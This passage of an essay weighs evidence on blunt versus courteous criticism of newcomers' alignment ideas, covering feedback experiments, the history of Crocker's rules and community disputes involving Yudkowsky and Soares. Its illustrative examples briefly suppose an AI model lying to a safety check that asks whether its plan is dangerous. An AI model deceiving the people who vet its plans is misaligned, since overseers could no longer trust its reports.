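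In one experiment, 117 business students played managers and appraised people hired online. The gap disappeared among managers who were first warned that the employee was unlikely to see the evaluation as they did. It also disappeared in another study when the employee asked for feedback that was as accurate as possible. A $10 bonus for being understood made managers more accurate too. As Schaerer and Swaab describe them, none of these remedies involved telling managers to be less courteous. Schaerer and Swaab advise managers to use clear and specific language and to ask the employee to paraphrase what they have heard. They also warn about what could happen if evaluations become too harsh.

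### Softened comments on student essays

Teachers' comments on essays resemble feedback on early ideas more closely, because the student has to act on them. In *Sugaring the pill*, Hyland and Hyland (2001) followed the written comments of two teachers throughout a course in English as a second language. The teachers often softened criticism with praise, and they also hedged it or phrased it as a question. Some students failed to understand comments because the wording was so indirect.

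Treglia (2008), in *Feedback on Feedback*, reports that those teachers had softened 68 per cent of their comments, and that the six students in the study found praise followed by criticism too obvious to be sincere. By contrast, the 14 American college students in Treglia's own study said that they understood softened and direct comments equally well and acted on both, and none of those interviewed doubted the teachers' sincerity.

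These studies are tiny, but the difference has plausible explanations. Treglia's teachers softened only 15 per cent of their comments, so students saw plenty of direct ones. All 14 students also said they asked the teacher when they didn't understand something. A newcomer with a single reply from a stranger may not feel able to do that. Students' reports of their own understanding are also unreliable, because someone who has misread a comment usually doesn't know it.

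Praise may crowd out criticism less than defenders of blunt feedback fear. In *An exploratory field study of students' memory for written feedback comments* (2024), 279 students received feedback on a practice exam and, a few days later, remembered only about 25 per cent of the comments. They were more likely to remember criticism than praise. So a line of thanks probably won't make a newcomer forget the verdict, but putting the verdict among ten smaller comments might.

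### In the cockpit

In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, a report for NASA, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) analysed 1,725 utterances from the cockpit recordings of eight accidents and rated how indirect or tentative they were. Junior crew members softened their speech more than their superiors did. Softening also contributed when crew members failed to get a new topic discussed or to persuade the captain to accept a suggestion.

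One of the eight flights, a United Airlines flight, ran out of fuel near Portland in 1978 while the crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. When the captain talked of another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer answered, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here". The engineer stated the danger clearly but left the captain to conclude that they should land.

All eight recorded flights ended in accidents, so the recordings can't show how often softened suggestions succeed on ordinary flights. Crew members may also soften a suggestion because they are unsure of it, and the captain may then have a good reason to ignore it. Other research describes softened speech as a feature of crews rated highly for safety. In a cockpit, the problem is a junior person failing to get through to a senior one, whereas newcomers tend to study every word from a senior researcher, though they can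 still misread an ambiguous remark.

Pilots' speech also shows that a person can soften a request and still make it explicit. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) sorted requests by how direct and explicit they were. "Turn 30° right" is a command, while "Which direction would you like to deviate?" leaves the decision to the other pilot. "I think we need to deviate right about now" is gentler than the command but still makes clear that the plane needs to change course.

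### Three replies to one idea

In another invented proposal, before an AI model acts, developers ask it whether its plan is dangerous and block any plan it calls dangerous. A senior researcher who thinks the idea is hopeless could send any of these replies.

| Reply | Does it name the flaw? | Does it give the verdict? | Is it courteous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Interesting direction, though I wonder about deception." | Vaguely | No | Yes |
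| "This fails if the model lies; I would drop it." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Thanks for sending this, and I'm sorry to be discouraging. It fails if the model lies; I would drop it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A conscientious newcomer could respond to the first reply by spending three months on a lie detector for the model. The second reply would prevent that, and so would the third, which contains the same verdict and is ten words longer.

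"I would drop it" is the most important part of both. Without it, "This fails if the model lies" is blunt but ambiguous, because the newcomer can't tell whether the critic thinks the flaw is fatal or wants it fixed. The critic would have described the danger without saying what to do about it, as the flight engineer did.

The evidence gives critics good reason to avoid hedges they don't mean, questions that stand in for verdicts, and praise they don't believe. It gives them much less reason to cut thanks or an apology from a reply that states the verdict plainly. None of these studies directly compared replies like the second and third, so the thanks might still make some newcomers take the verdict less seriously. Researchers could easily test this by sending newcomers one version or the other and asking them a day later whether the critic would continue with the idea.

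A rule that critics must say in every reply what they would do with the idea deals directly with missing verdicts, and it is as simple as a ban on all softening. A critic could obey the ban by writing only "What about deception?", which contains neither courtesy nor a verdict. There is still a decent argument for the ban. Critics are bad at noticing when they have been unclear, and someone who starts with thanks may drift into "perhaps" and "might" without realising that the verdict has gone. The ban requires no skill or self-knowledge, and it may suit people who know they can't write "thank you" and "drop it" in the same message.

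A newcomer who receives the first reply can also ask, "Would you drop this?" In the appraisal experiments, asking for accuracy was enough to close the gap. But the newcomer will only think to ask if they already suspect that the polite reply is hiding something.

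## What blunt criticism does to the learner

A critic who writes "I would drop it" hopes the newcomer will drop the idea, learn why it failed and come back with a better one. But a newcomer who understands the message might instead defend the idea for another month, or stop showing their ideas to anyone. The case for bluntness holds only if a blunt reply works at least as well as a courteous one with the same verdict and reason.

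Psychologists have run many experiments on criticism, but very few hold the criticism fixed and vary only how much it is softened. Most compare bad news with good news. A senior researcher who thinks an idea is hopeless has no honest good news to give, so these experiments don't directly address how to word the verdict. Others compare considerate criticism with insults.

### Good news and bad news

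*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But it made performance worse in more than a third of cases.

In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi write that they found no evidence that information about failure and information about success differ in their average effect. They suggested that feedback works less well the more it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. If so, a critic who says "your second AI earns nothing for reporting hidden flaws" should help more than one who says "you haven't understood the problem", however politely either critic puts it.

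Later writers don't always report this result accurately. Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, cites the same meta-analysis for the claim that positive feedback reliably improves performance, while negative feedback often brings smaller gains, none, or a decline. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kluger and DeNisi's own account. In at least one experiment, reported in *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance*, people who received negative feedback outperformed those who received positive feedback. They set higher goals and performed better still when the criticism was more credible. Newcomers usually find senior researchers credible, so this result is mildly encouraging for critics, whether or not they soften what they write.

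### Learning from being wrong

A newcomer might also learn little from a refutation because it is unpleasant to think about. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, tested something close to this in five studies with 1,674 people. In one version of the task, participants saw two symbols from an ancient script and guessed which one represented an animal. The researchers told them whether they were right, which revealed what both symbols meant because there were only two. Participants then had to say which symbol represented a non-living object, and those who had guessed wrong did worse. Chicago Booth reports that people who watched somebody else guess learned equally well from wrong answers and right ones. The researchers concluded that failure threatens people's egos, so they stop paying attention.

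*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* describes a serious flaw in the task. Suppose someone guesses that the first symbol is the animal and then forgets the feedback. When later asked which symbol is the object, they will pick the second, to be consistent. That answer is correct only if their original guess was, so a person who has learned nothing gets full marks after success and zero after failure. The commentary supports this with an experiment that reproduced the gap without giving participants any feedback. Fishbach's 2026 review lists consistency as one of two obstacles in the task, but still treats the low scores as evidence that people learn less from failure.

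Even if the original result is right, it compares failure with success, and wording feedback differently can't make a doomed idea succeed. Fishbach's review also includes a more useful comparison, between failing and only watching. Learners who tried to answer a question before seeing the answer learned more than those who saw both together, particularly if they were confident. So a newcomer may well learn more from having their own idea refuted than from reading a list of standard objections beforehand. But the learners in those experiments saw the right answer as soon as they had failed, while a newcomer who is told "This won't work" doesn't find out what would work, or even what went wrong.

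### Beginners and experts

Beginners may react to criticism differently from the people who give it. *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (Finkelstein and Fishbach, 2011) reports a study in which 87 American students rated how much they would like a French teacher who emphasised their strengths, and one who emphasised their mistakes and how to fix them. Students in advanced classes preferred the teacher who focused on mistakes, by 5.45 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale. Beginners liked the two about equally, at 4.92 and 4.96.

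In another experiment, Finkelstein and Fishbach studied what 81 people did after receiving feedback. Participants either were regulars in campus environmental groups, who counted as experts, or belonged to no such group. Everyone listed what they did for the environment. Two weeks later, a supposed consultant told them either that their recycling was effective, or that it was ineffective and they should sort items more carefully. Participants then said how much of a $25 lottery prize they would give to Greenpeace if they won.

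| | Average pledge after positive feedback | Average pledge after negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | $2.92 | $8.53 |
| Novices | $8.31 | $1.24 |

Finkelstein and Fishbach think experts and novices take criticism to mean different things. Experts have already committed themselves, so they take it as a sign that they need to try harder. Novices are still deciding whether the goal is worth pursuing and whether they can manage it, so they take it as a reason to stop. Only 30 per cent of the novices pledged anything after criticism, compared with 81 per cent after positive feedback.

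Senior researchers who would be motivated by a blunt no may wrongly expect a newcomer to feel the same. A newcomer may also take "I would drop it" as a verdict on their future in alignment when the critic meant only one proposal. A critic who thinks the person should carry on can prevent that by writing "I would drop this idea and try another".

There are good reasons not to rely on this result too much, starting with the fact that the experiment measured pledges to Greenpeace rather than learning. It also didn't test bluntness, since Finkelstein and Fishbach count criticism as feedback only if it is constructive, and the consultant's remarks were mild. Many newcomers to alignment have left a job or a degree to work on it, which might make them more like the committed environmentalists. And the novices weren't trying to avoid criticism. When they had to choose which kind of feedback to get,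 74 per cent asked to hear about their ineffective actions, so people can evidently want criticism without being energised by it.

Feeling like an expert may matter as much as being one. In another experiment, Finkelstein and Fishbach asked women how often they had manicures. The first group answered on a scale that ran up to "once a week", which made most of them feel like beginners. The second group's scale ran up to "more than once every 2 years", which made them feel like experts. After criticism of their nail care, the second group would pay $19.77 for a manicure and the first group $12.47. The experiment had only 53 women across all its conditions, and manicures are very different from research, but a critic who treats a newcomer as a colleague might get a better response to the same objection.

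### When the critic attacks the person

The most alarming findings come from studies of contemptuous criticism. In *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (Baron, 1988), 83 undergraduates received either constructive or destructive comments on their work. Constructive comments were specific and considerate, and didn't blame a poor result on the student's own qualities. Destructive comments were general and inconsiderate, and did blame the student. One said that the whole thing needed fixing and that "maybe it's just a lack of talent". Students who received destructive comments reported more anger and tension, and expected to resist the critic more in later disagreements.

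In a second experiment with 106 undergraduates, Baron found that people who received destructive criticism also set lower goals on two further tasks, and felt less capable of doing them, than people who received no feedback. If newcomers react the same way, a contemptuous reply can be worse for them than no reply.

Baron's destructive comments were vague, inconsiderate and personal all at once, so nobody can tell which of these caused the harm. Critics of blunt feedback still sometimes use this kind of evidence against bluntness in general. A comment such as "This fails if the model lies; I would drop it" is inconsiderate at most, because it names a specific flaw and makes no guess about the newcomer's talent.

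The bare verdict is harder to defend. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026) studied destructive criticism with 402 full-time employees in the United States, and linked it to lasting emotional damage, reduced performance and people leaving their jobs. The paper's description of destructive criticism covers dismissiveness and judgement without guidance as well as character attacks and public shaming. A senior researcher who posts only "This won't work" under a public proposal has given judgement without guidance, and the newcomer could easily take it as dismissive. But because the paper groups these behaviours together, it can't show how much harm a bare verdict does by itself, and being shamed in front of colleagues probably does far more.

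### Giving the reason for the criticism

A learner who doesn't know why someone is criticising them may suspect dislike or prejudice. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and white undergraduates detailed, mostly negative comments from a white reviewer on their essays. Some students received only the criticism. Others also received general praise for their enthusiasm and style. A third group read that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed the student could meet them.

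Black students who received only criticism were much more likely than white students to think the reviewer was biased, and they reported the lowest motivation. The difference in perceived bias disappeared when the reviewer also invoked high standards and assured students of their ability. In a second experiment, invoking high standards without that assurance did not restore Black students' motivation.

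Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing bluntness, because the first two groups differed only in whether praise accompanied the criticism. According to a later summary in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), Black students responded no better to criticism with praise than to criticism alone. Defenders of bluntness can reasonably cite this against opening every rejection with a compliment, but it gives them no reason to leave out the sentence that did help, which explained why the critic bothered to reply. The experiment measured what students said about their motivation soon afterwards, which may not match what they went on to do.

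Yeager and colleagues tested behaviour in 44 seventh-graders at an American school. Teachers wrote comments on the pupils' essays, and the researchers attached one of two handwritten notes to each essay at random. One note said the teacher was commenting because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were there to give the pupil feedback. The pupils then had about a week to hand in a revised essay if they wanted to.

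| | Revised after the neutral note | Revised after the high-expectations note |
|---|---|---|
| African American pupils | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| White pupils | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

After adjusting for factors such as the quality of the first draft, Yeager and colleagues put the figures for African American pupils at 17 and 71 per cent. The unadjusted gap, however, is four children, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. In a second study, they found that the note improved pupils' final drafts.

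Attempts to extend the result have had less success. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) tried a similar message on 94 undergraduates and did not reproduce the effect. These students already trusted their university and instructors, so the message may have had little mistrust to remove. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, describe a course that teaches teachers the method, but their largest pilot, with 36 teachers, measured changes in the teachers rather than in what pupils learned.

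Newcomers with no standing in the field who write to a stranger might well lack trust, so the method seems worth trying in alignment, but it fits awkwardly there in two ways. First, Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with middling grades, partly because failing pupils would have found the assurance insincere. A senior researcher who knows only one bad idea of the newcomer's can't honestly promise that the newcomer will meet a high standard. Second, the researchers counted a revised essay as a success, whereas a critic who has found a fatal flaw wants the newcomer to stop revising. If it's true, the critic can avoid both problems by saying, "I'm telling you this because I'd like to see your next idea."

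Some ways of softening criticism can make things worse. *Does My Teacher Believe I Can Improve?* reports an experiment with 187 people learning English as a second language. Those who received consoling feedback were more likely than the others to think that the teacher saw their ability as fixed, and they felt less competent, even compared with a control group. The feedback did not significantly affect their own beliefs about whether language ability can change. It would be kinder for a senior researcher to leave out consolation such as "don't worry, hardly anyone is cut out for this."

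### Honesty in close relationships

People often avoid giving honest criticism because they expect it to go badly. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned some people to be honest in all their conversations for a period, and others to be kind or to pay attention to how they communicated. In another experiment, described in UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, people gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them. Across these experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer together than participants had expected.

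A senior researcher who withholds a verdict for fear of hurting someone may therefore be worrying too much. But the participants gave their negative feedback to partners who presumably knew they meant well, while someone who gets a one-line reply from a stranger has no past relationship to judge it by. Honest feedback can also be gentle. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) concludes that honest feedback at work can help people grow and get on better, especially when the speaker makes it easier to receive, but that honesty that causes unnecessary harm can damage relationships.

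In *Selective (dis)honesty*, nearly 300 participants rated people who gave honest feedback to everyone as more trustworthy than people whose feedback was too positive. This is good evidence for telling newcomers the truth, but not for telling it bluntly rather than gently, because the experiment compared honest feedback with misleading feedback.

In American Scientist's *The Psychology of Conflict Avoidance* (2026), Levine cites health care research showing that people delivering bad news tend to think omitting something is more acceptable than giving false hope, while recipients see omission as very dangerous. She advises giving the news and stating the intention behind it, for example by saying that you think the person can handle it. A similar approach worked for Cohen and colleagues.

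The main experiments varied quite different things, and in most of them it wasn't bluntness.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they vary bluntness? |
|---|---|---|
| Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach | Whether people heard that they were right or wrong | No |
| Finkelstein and Fishbach | Whether constructive feedback was positive or negative | No |
| Baron | Specificity, consideration and blame, all together | Only mixed with hostility and vagueness |
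| Cohen and colleagues | Praise, or a message about standards and ability, added to criticism | Yes, by adding praise |
| Yeager and colleagues | A note explaining the purpose of the comments | No, the comments were of the same kind |
| Levine and Cohen | Instructions to be honest or kind | Partly, since honest people could still be tactful |

### A list kept private

Alignment researchers have described how bluntness affects people. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which was scathing about other people's work on the problem. Paul Christiano responded with a list of his agreements and disagreements. In a comment on Christiano's post, Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, mentioned having privately written a similar list of disagreements weeks earlier. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and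 wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano had done it first.

Several readers told Yudkowsky that his own manner was to blame. One said he had a blind spot about his position as a community leader, and argued that when someone so respected writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone's plans are, people stop proposing plans, whatever he meant them to conclude. A reader called swarriner wanted to take part as a layperson but would never post questions or criticisms on LessWrong, expecting condescension, if not from Yudkowsky, then from somebody who had learned from his example.

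Marks gave a more mundane explanation, and said he was trying to list his true reasons rather than flattering ones. The most important was that turning his private notes into a proper post would take a lot of work. The second was his fear that people would treat his views as the ramblings of a self-important newcomer, at a time when he needed to protect his reputation. He also expected someone better known to write a better reply, felt anxious about posting in general, and worried that his anger about Yudkowsky's list would show. Finally, with a weight of about 1 per cent, he had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture and didn't want Yudkowsky to know him as the unpleasant man with the angry list.

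Yudkowsky's tone accounts for only part of this. A gentler tone would not have made the post quicker to write. But it takes little more to discourage newcomers who already fear looking foolish, and contempt from a leading figure would worsen the kind of fear Marks gives as his second reason.

Another participant said they would ask Yudkowsky first for an opinion on their plans, because he is blunt and unfiltered. Since he plainly isn't trying to look professional or impressive, they found it easier to tell what he was trying to do, and they trusted him to recognise a good idea even if it came from a nobody. Most of the experiments don't measure this advantage of bluntness. Praise from someone who never flatters is worth having, but a critic can earn the same trust by being reliably honest. Rudeness is poor evidence of honesty, since people can also be rude to impress an audience.

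A well-known user said they coped with Yudkowsky by treating him as a source of claims, some of them interesting and true, and telling themselves not to care whether he thought them a fool. Someone replied that people do care, and that on LessWrong anyone who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard than anyone who agreed with him. The first user accepted that the incentives were bad, and blamed Yudkowsky's condescension and rudeness along with other failures, including those of readers who gang up to defend him. If that's right, harshness from a senior researcher leads to fewer comments and a larger share that agree, so the researcher hears fewer of the objections that could correct a mistaken verdict.

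At least one person in the thread said that the site's hostility kept them from posting, and explained how, which is good evidence that this can happen. The thread is poor evidence of how often it happens, because people who left in silence don't appear in it, and even swarriner, who promised never to post criticisms, was posting one. People whom a blunt reply had saved from a bad idea had no particular reason to join an argument about withheld disagreement, and some of them may not know that they were saved. The complaints also concern a long public post and a reputation for condescension, so they are much stronger evidence against harsh feedback than against a private reply of two plain sentences.

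Measuring how many newcomers blunt feedback drives away would take a much larger study than anyone has run. In an earlier example with invented numbers, the benefit of blunt wording disappeared if it drove away an extra 2.6 newcomers in every hundred. Suppose that 10 per cent give up after a courteous rejection and 12.6 per cent after a blunt one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 2,300 newcomers in each group, or 4,600 in total, which is more than twice as many people as completed applications for MATS's cohort 10.0. A much smaller study could show whether bluntness drives away one newcomer in five, but the field may be unable to detect a smaller effect that would still cancel the benefit of blunt wording.

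## Crocker's rules and consent to bluntness

A newcomer can invite blunt feedback by declaring Crocker's rules. If someone objects that a blunt reply might hurt the newcomer, the critic can answer that the newcomer requested bluntness. The strength of this answer depends on what the newcomer agreed to and whether they could comfortably have said no.

### What a person declares

The usual statement of the rules comes from the website of SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. People often copy it when they declare the rules, as the programmer Ben Kuhn did in *I declare Crocker's Rules today*. Declaring the rules allows other people to optimise their messages for information and not for being nice. The person declaring them accepts full responsibility for their own mind, so if they take offence, it's their own fault. Anyone may call them a moron and claim to be doing them a favour. Two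 people who have declared the rules should be able to tell each other everything relevant in the shortest possible time.

The SL4 text also sets some limits. Declaring the rules doesn't give someone the right to insult other people; it only frees others from worrying about insulting that person. Others don't have to reciprocate, because people declare the rules for their own benefit. According to the text, nobody should declare them without the mental discipline to cope with what follows.

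Crocker's rules permit a critic even to call someone a moron, but the purpose of that permission is to let information through. A critic who writes "You reward the second AI only for flaws that people can confirm" needn't consider whether the newcomer will feel stupid. A critic who is trying to make the newcomer feel stupid is no longer optimising for information. "You're a moron" might be the critic's sincere opinion, but it contains no information about the idea.

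A newcomer who declares Crocker's rules gives up niceness, but hasn't asked for a short reply or one without a reason. "This won't work" is a poor response to them because it contains so little information.

### A mailing list in 1999

The rules are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer, but it's unclear when he first stated them. The name was already in use on 28 September 1999, when Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Crocker's Rules*, told the Extropians mailing list that he was operating under them. (The Extropians hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other human limits.) Yudkowsky had "always construed" the rules to mean that others could say anything to him, and that if he took offence, it was his own fault. He didn't take them to mean that he could say anything he liked and blame others for being offended.

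Crocker joined the discussion the same day. In *Re: Crocker's Rules* (1999), he wrote that he tried not to give offence, but that some people were so fragile that they stifled communication. He wondered what anyone could do when a listener took offence at "the simple honest content of the message". In a later post, he imagined a scale of tolerance from 1, where speakers must apologise for even the slightest offence, to 10, where they may be as inflammatory as they like and listeners must put up with it. He placed himself at 8 or 9 and society at 4 or 5. He thought listeners were obliged to tolerate speech they disliked, though they could stop listening.

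Crocker described what listeners in general ought to do, while Yudkowsky described a commitment that a person chooses to make. If all listeners had a duty to tolerate bluntness, a senior researcher wouldn't need a newcomer's permission to be blunt. People now use "Crocker's rules" to mean Yudkowsky's version, and the SL4 text follows his posts closely.

Later accounts of the origin are less reliable. *Crocker's Rules*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum whose listed authors include "A legion of trolls" and "bogus", describes Crocker as an early contributor to Wikipedia who helped form its rules. He may have been, but Crocker's rules are older than Wikipedia, which began in 2001.

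A commenter on a 2026 blog post about Crocker's rules, who remembered being present when people "invented" them, complained that the post was too concerned with style. The commenter said the rules were a response to taboos, and that declaring them meant promising not to treat any good-faith discussion as offensive, whatever its subject.

The 1999 posts partly support this. Crocker complained about offence at content, and Yudkowsky wrote that the rules applied to offence at subject matter. But in the same message Yudkowsky listed bluntness and personal insults among the things people shouldn't object to, and his original declaration mentioned saving time. The rules seem to have covered both subject and style from early on. If they had covered only taboo subjects, they would have little bearing on alignment feedback, since nobody considers it taboo to say that a reporter might lie about a diamond.

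### A waiver and its limits

Declaring Crocker's rules resembles signing a legal waiver, in which a person gives up a claim they would otherwise have against others. People normally expect critics to take some care over their feelings, and someone who declares Crocker's rules gives up the right to complain when critics don't.

A waiver binds only the person who makes it. Kathryn Aegis, another member of the list, misunderstood this and thought the rules could work only if two people explicitly agreed to them, and that they amounted to demanding one kind of treatment while giving another (Aegis, 1999). Yudkowsky answered that they were "a mental discipline, not an agreement". Anyone could be rude to him, whether or not they had declared the rules themselves, and he didn't expect the same freedom in return. In another reply, he explained that the rules covered only incoming messages. Declaring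 Crocker's rules therefore gives a senior researcher no additional right to be blunt with newcomers.

The declaration doesn't oblige the critic to be blunt either. A critic who would rather write "Thanks for sending this" can still write it.

People easily turn the permission to be blunt into a demand for bluntness. The 2026 post *I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules* calls the rules a mutual agreement and urges readers to adopt them. Its author admits thinking less of colleagues who open with apologies and pleasantries. That pressures other people to change how they write, which the original rules never did. The author also describes someone who declares the rules as telling others that "your feelings about how I might receive this are your problem". A commenter pointed out that this is backwards, because the person declaring the rules is supposed to take responsibility for their own feelings.

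A waiver answers the objection that bluntness wrongs the recipient. Someone who asks a friend to wake them at five in the morning can't reasonably complain that the friend was inconsiderate, even if they feel dreadful. Similarly, a newcomer who freely asked for an unsoftened verdict has little ground for saying that the critic had no right to give one. In Brown and Levinson's terms, both sides have now accepted that efficiency matters more than face, so the critic no longer has to rely on greater power to be blunt.

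A newcomer's declaration of Crocker's rules is some evidence that they expect to learn more from "I would drop it" than from the same words with thanks in front, but it doesn't show that they will. People often know what suits them, but they can be wrong, and novices who choose to hear criticism may still lose heart when they get it.

A LessWrong user has asked for evidence that Crocker's rules work. Comparing people who declare them with people who don't would be misleading, because thick-skinned people are probably more likely to declare them and might do well with any kind of feedback. A better experiment would recruit only newcomers who had declared the rules. Half would get a blunt reply and half a courteous one with the same verdict and reason. A month later, the experimenters would check who had understood the flaw in their idea and who was still working on alignment. If the two groups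 did equally well, the declaration would make bluntness acceptable but wouldn't be a reason to prefer it.

The rules could plausibly also help by encouraging nervous critics to share criticism they would otherwise withhold, but newcomers may not need to give up courtesy to get this benefit. In the appraisal experiments, employees who asked for accurate feedback got clearer feedback without telling their managers to stop being nice.

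### When refusing looks weak

Dan Fabulich, one of the critics in 1999, argued that the rules insult everyone who doesn't adopt them, because if declaring them is a good idea and takes mental discipline, people who don't must be lazy or stupid. Yudkowsky called this a non sequitur. He meant "discipline" in the sense that mathematics or bridge-building is a discipline, and nobody is contemptible for not having learned to build bridges. He considered failing to follow Crocker's rules neither a significant wrong nor a despicable one.

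Yudkowsky was right that Fabulich's conclusion doesn't follow, but newcomers may still fear that other people will draw it. He had described the discipline as requiring deep self-awareness and emotional maturity. A newcomer who wants to impress senior researchers would like to seem mature, and declaring the rules is easy. If everyone else on a training programme has declared them, the one person who hasn't may look fragile. A declaration made for that reason is weak evidence that the newcomer wants blunt feedback.

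Yudkowsky himself wrote that he wouldn't want people to adopt Crocker's rules because of peer pressure, since those who weren't ready would probably permanently damage their chances of developing the discipline.

### Promising not to be hurt

He was responding to the programmer Hal Finney, who had argued (1999) that most people can't follow the rules. They may try not to take offence and still be hurt, then hide it from others or even from themselves, which leads to resentment. Finney preferred a maxim from computer network design, to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. By that maxim, people should try neither to take offence nor to give it.

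Finney's objection separates the declaration's permission to speak bluntly from its promise about how the person will react. Anybody can give that permission, but they may be unable to keep the promise. A newcomer who has never had a senior researcher reject months of their thinking in one line can only guess how it will feel, and may keep the promise in public while suffering in private.

Consent to bluntness under Crocker's rules is hard to withdraw. Once a newcomer has announced that any offence is their own fault, asking a critic to be gentler looks like admitting failure. A newcomer also has little choice if the only alternative to blunt feedback is no feedback, although the SL4 text doesn't forbid them from changing their mind and Crocker thought listeners could always stop listening.

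Kuhn's declaration avoids several of these problems. He posted a form that operated under Crocker's rules until late on a Wednesday night. He invited readers to tell him whether he wore too much cologne, whether his whole worldview was flawed, or whether he was an amazing and inspiring human being. The offer expired automatically, so he never had to withdraw it.

Kuhn thought a big problem with Crocker's rules was that people don't believe the promise not to take offence, so he made his feedback form anonymous. He might still be offended, but not at anyone in particular. Anonymity probably works well for comments about someone's cologne, but it works less well for an alignment proposal, because the newcomer can't ask the critic what they meant, suggest a fix to them, or know whether they have any experience. Kuhn did let people sign their comments if they wanted him to follow up.

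### Everyone else on the list

Critics often respond to early ideas in front of other people, who may not have agreed to bluntness. This problem came up in a 2018 discussion of Linux kernel maintainers on LWN, a Linux news site. In *Too many lords, not enough stewards*, farnz (2018) wrote that Crocker's rules work when everyone means well, but warned that people who don't can exploit them if nobody calls out bad behaviour.

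Neil Brown, a kernel developer, replied that the rules don't prevent anyone from objecting to a message. He would feel free to tell a correspondent that a message was unhelpful, or to ignore them for a while. He imagined a tag that maintainers could put beside their names to show that they accepted Crocker's rules on kernel mailing lists, promised to be polite themselves, and wanted to hear about any lapses. A programmer struggling to get a change accepted could then try someone with the tag.

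Brown's proposal follows Finney's maxim, and it also has the advantage that the people inviting blunt criticism would be the ones with power, since maintainers decide whose code gets in. They can take offence without risking their careers, and they may badly need to hear what others are afraid to tell them. The equivalent in alignment would be a senior researcher who declares Crocker's rules to newcomers and answers them courteously, much as Bohr sought out Feynman. In most discussions of blunt feedback, the newcomer declares the rules, which makes it harder to know whether the consent is free.

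Another reader, excors, pointed out that hundreds of people may read a message on a mailing list. Suppose Alice and Bob have both declared Crocker's rules, and Bob calls Alice a moron for her views on some code. Alice doesn't mind. Eve, who agrees with Alice but hasn't declared anything, feels the insult applies to her too. She keeps quiet, and may avoid Bob even in unrelated discussions. People like Eve gradually leave, until only those who can tolerate insults remain.

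In farnz's view, the best response is for somebody to restate what Bob presumably meant as a plain technical question and answer it. This shows Bob how he should have put it and Eve that others don't approve. But it also means bystanders have to reword Bob's remarks for him.

On LessWrong, a critic could send the verdict privately and post the technical objection in ordinary polite language. Other readers could still check the reasoning, and the verdict would not reflect badly on anyone else's early idea. Even a public reply of "This fails if the model lies; I would drop it" would probably do little harm to onlookers, since it insults no one. The audience matters much more if the critic becomes insulting.

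### Nate Soares and the missing warnings

Under Crocker's rules, the listener first agrees to bluntness. But in practice, critics often announce that they have an unusual manner, and people who keep talking to them seem to have accepted it. The most detailed public argument about this in alignment concerns Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found.

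The argument began in the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023), a dialogue about a year on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. So many comments were about Soares's manner that a LessWrong moderator moved them to a separate page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*.

In July 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, talked with Soares for about an hour and a half. Turner wrote that Soares had "bulldozed" him, which ended his excitement about engaging with MIRI and reduced his excitement about alignment theory. According to Turner's notes, Soares repeatedly said he hadn't yet ruled out some uncharitable explanation of Turner's reasoning. Soares largely agreed about the tone. He thought an onlooker would have described him as visibly frustrated, with a raised voice, and "mean in various of his replies".

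Turner emailed afterwards that he hadn't consented to this and wouldn't have agreed to talk if he had known. Soares apologised. He already had a list of warnings for researchers who were about to work with him, and he replied that he should obviously give it to anyone who wanted to discuss alignment ideas.

Over the following months, Soares expanded the list into a written communication guide. The team had started work by then, and some members got much more notice than others.

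| Team member | What they knew before working with Soares |
|---|---|
| Vivek Hebbar | Soares recalled listing the drawbacks on a long walk. Hebbar had only a fuzzy memory of it but trusted Soares's account. |
| Thomas Kwa | He had already had some technical conversations with Soares. |
| Peter Barnett | Soares hadn't warned him. He became fully aware of the problem at meetings in December 2022, and saw the guide after that. |
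| Jeremy Gillen | He joined in May 2023, and the others were able to tell him about the difficulties. |

Kwa first wrote that Soares had sent the team his guide, then corrected himself. The team had asked for tips on communicating with Soares, and someone who knew him sent the guide.

Soares explained that he had hired Hebbar, who had hired the others. He had expected Hebbar to warn them but never asked him to or checked that he had, which Soares called silly in retrospect. He had not planned to work with Hebbar's employees. One of them joined a call, then others did, and over some months he ended up in a room giving feedback on everyone's work. It never felt like the start of a new collaboration.

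Soares and Turner also disagreed about what the apology had promised. Soares said he had meant to add warnings to the things he tried, rather than take on a solemn responsibility to give them every time. Turner thought "obvious in hindsight" implied a lasting change. Soares later doubted that the guide was much use, because nobody on the team adopted the other ways of talking it offered. Lying on the floor in a funny hat while the other person stood seemed to work better.

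### Whether it was bluntness

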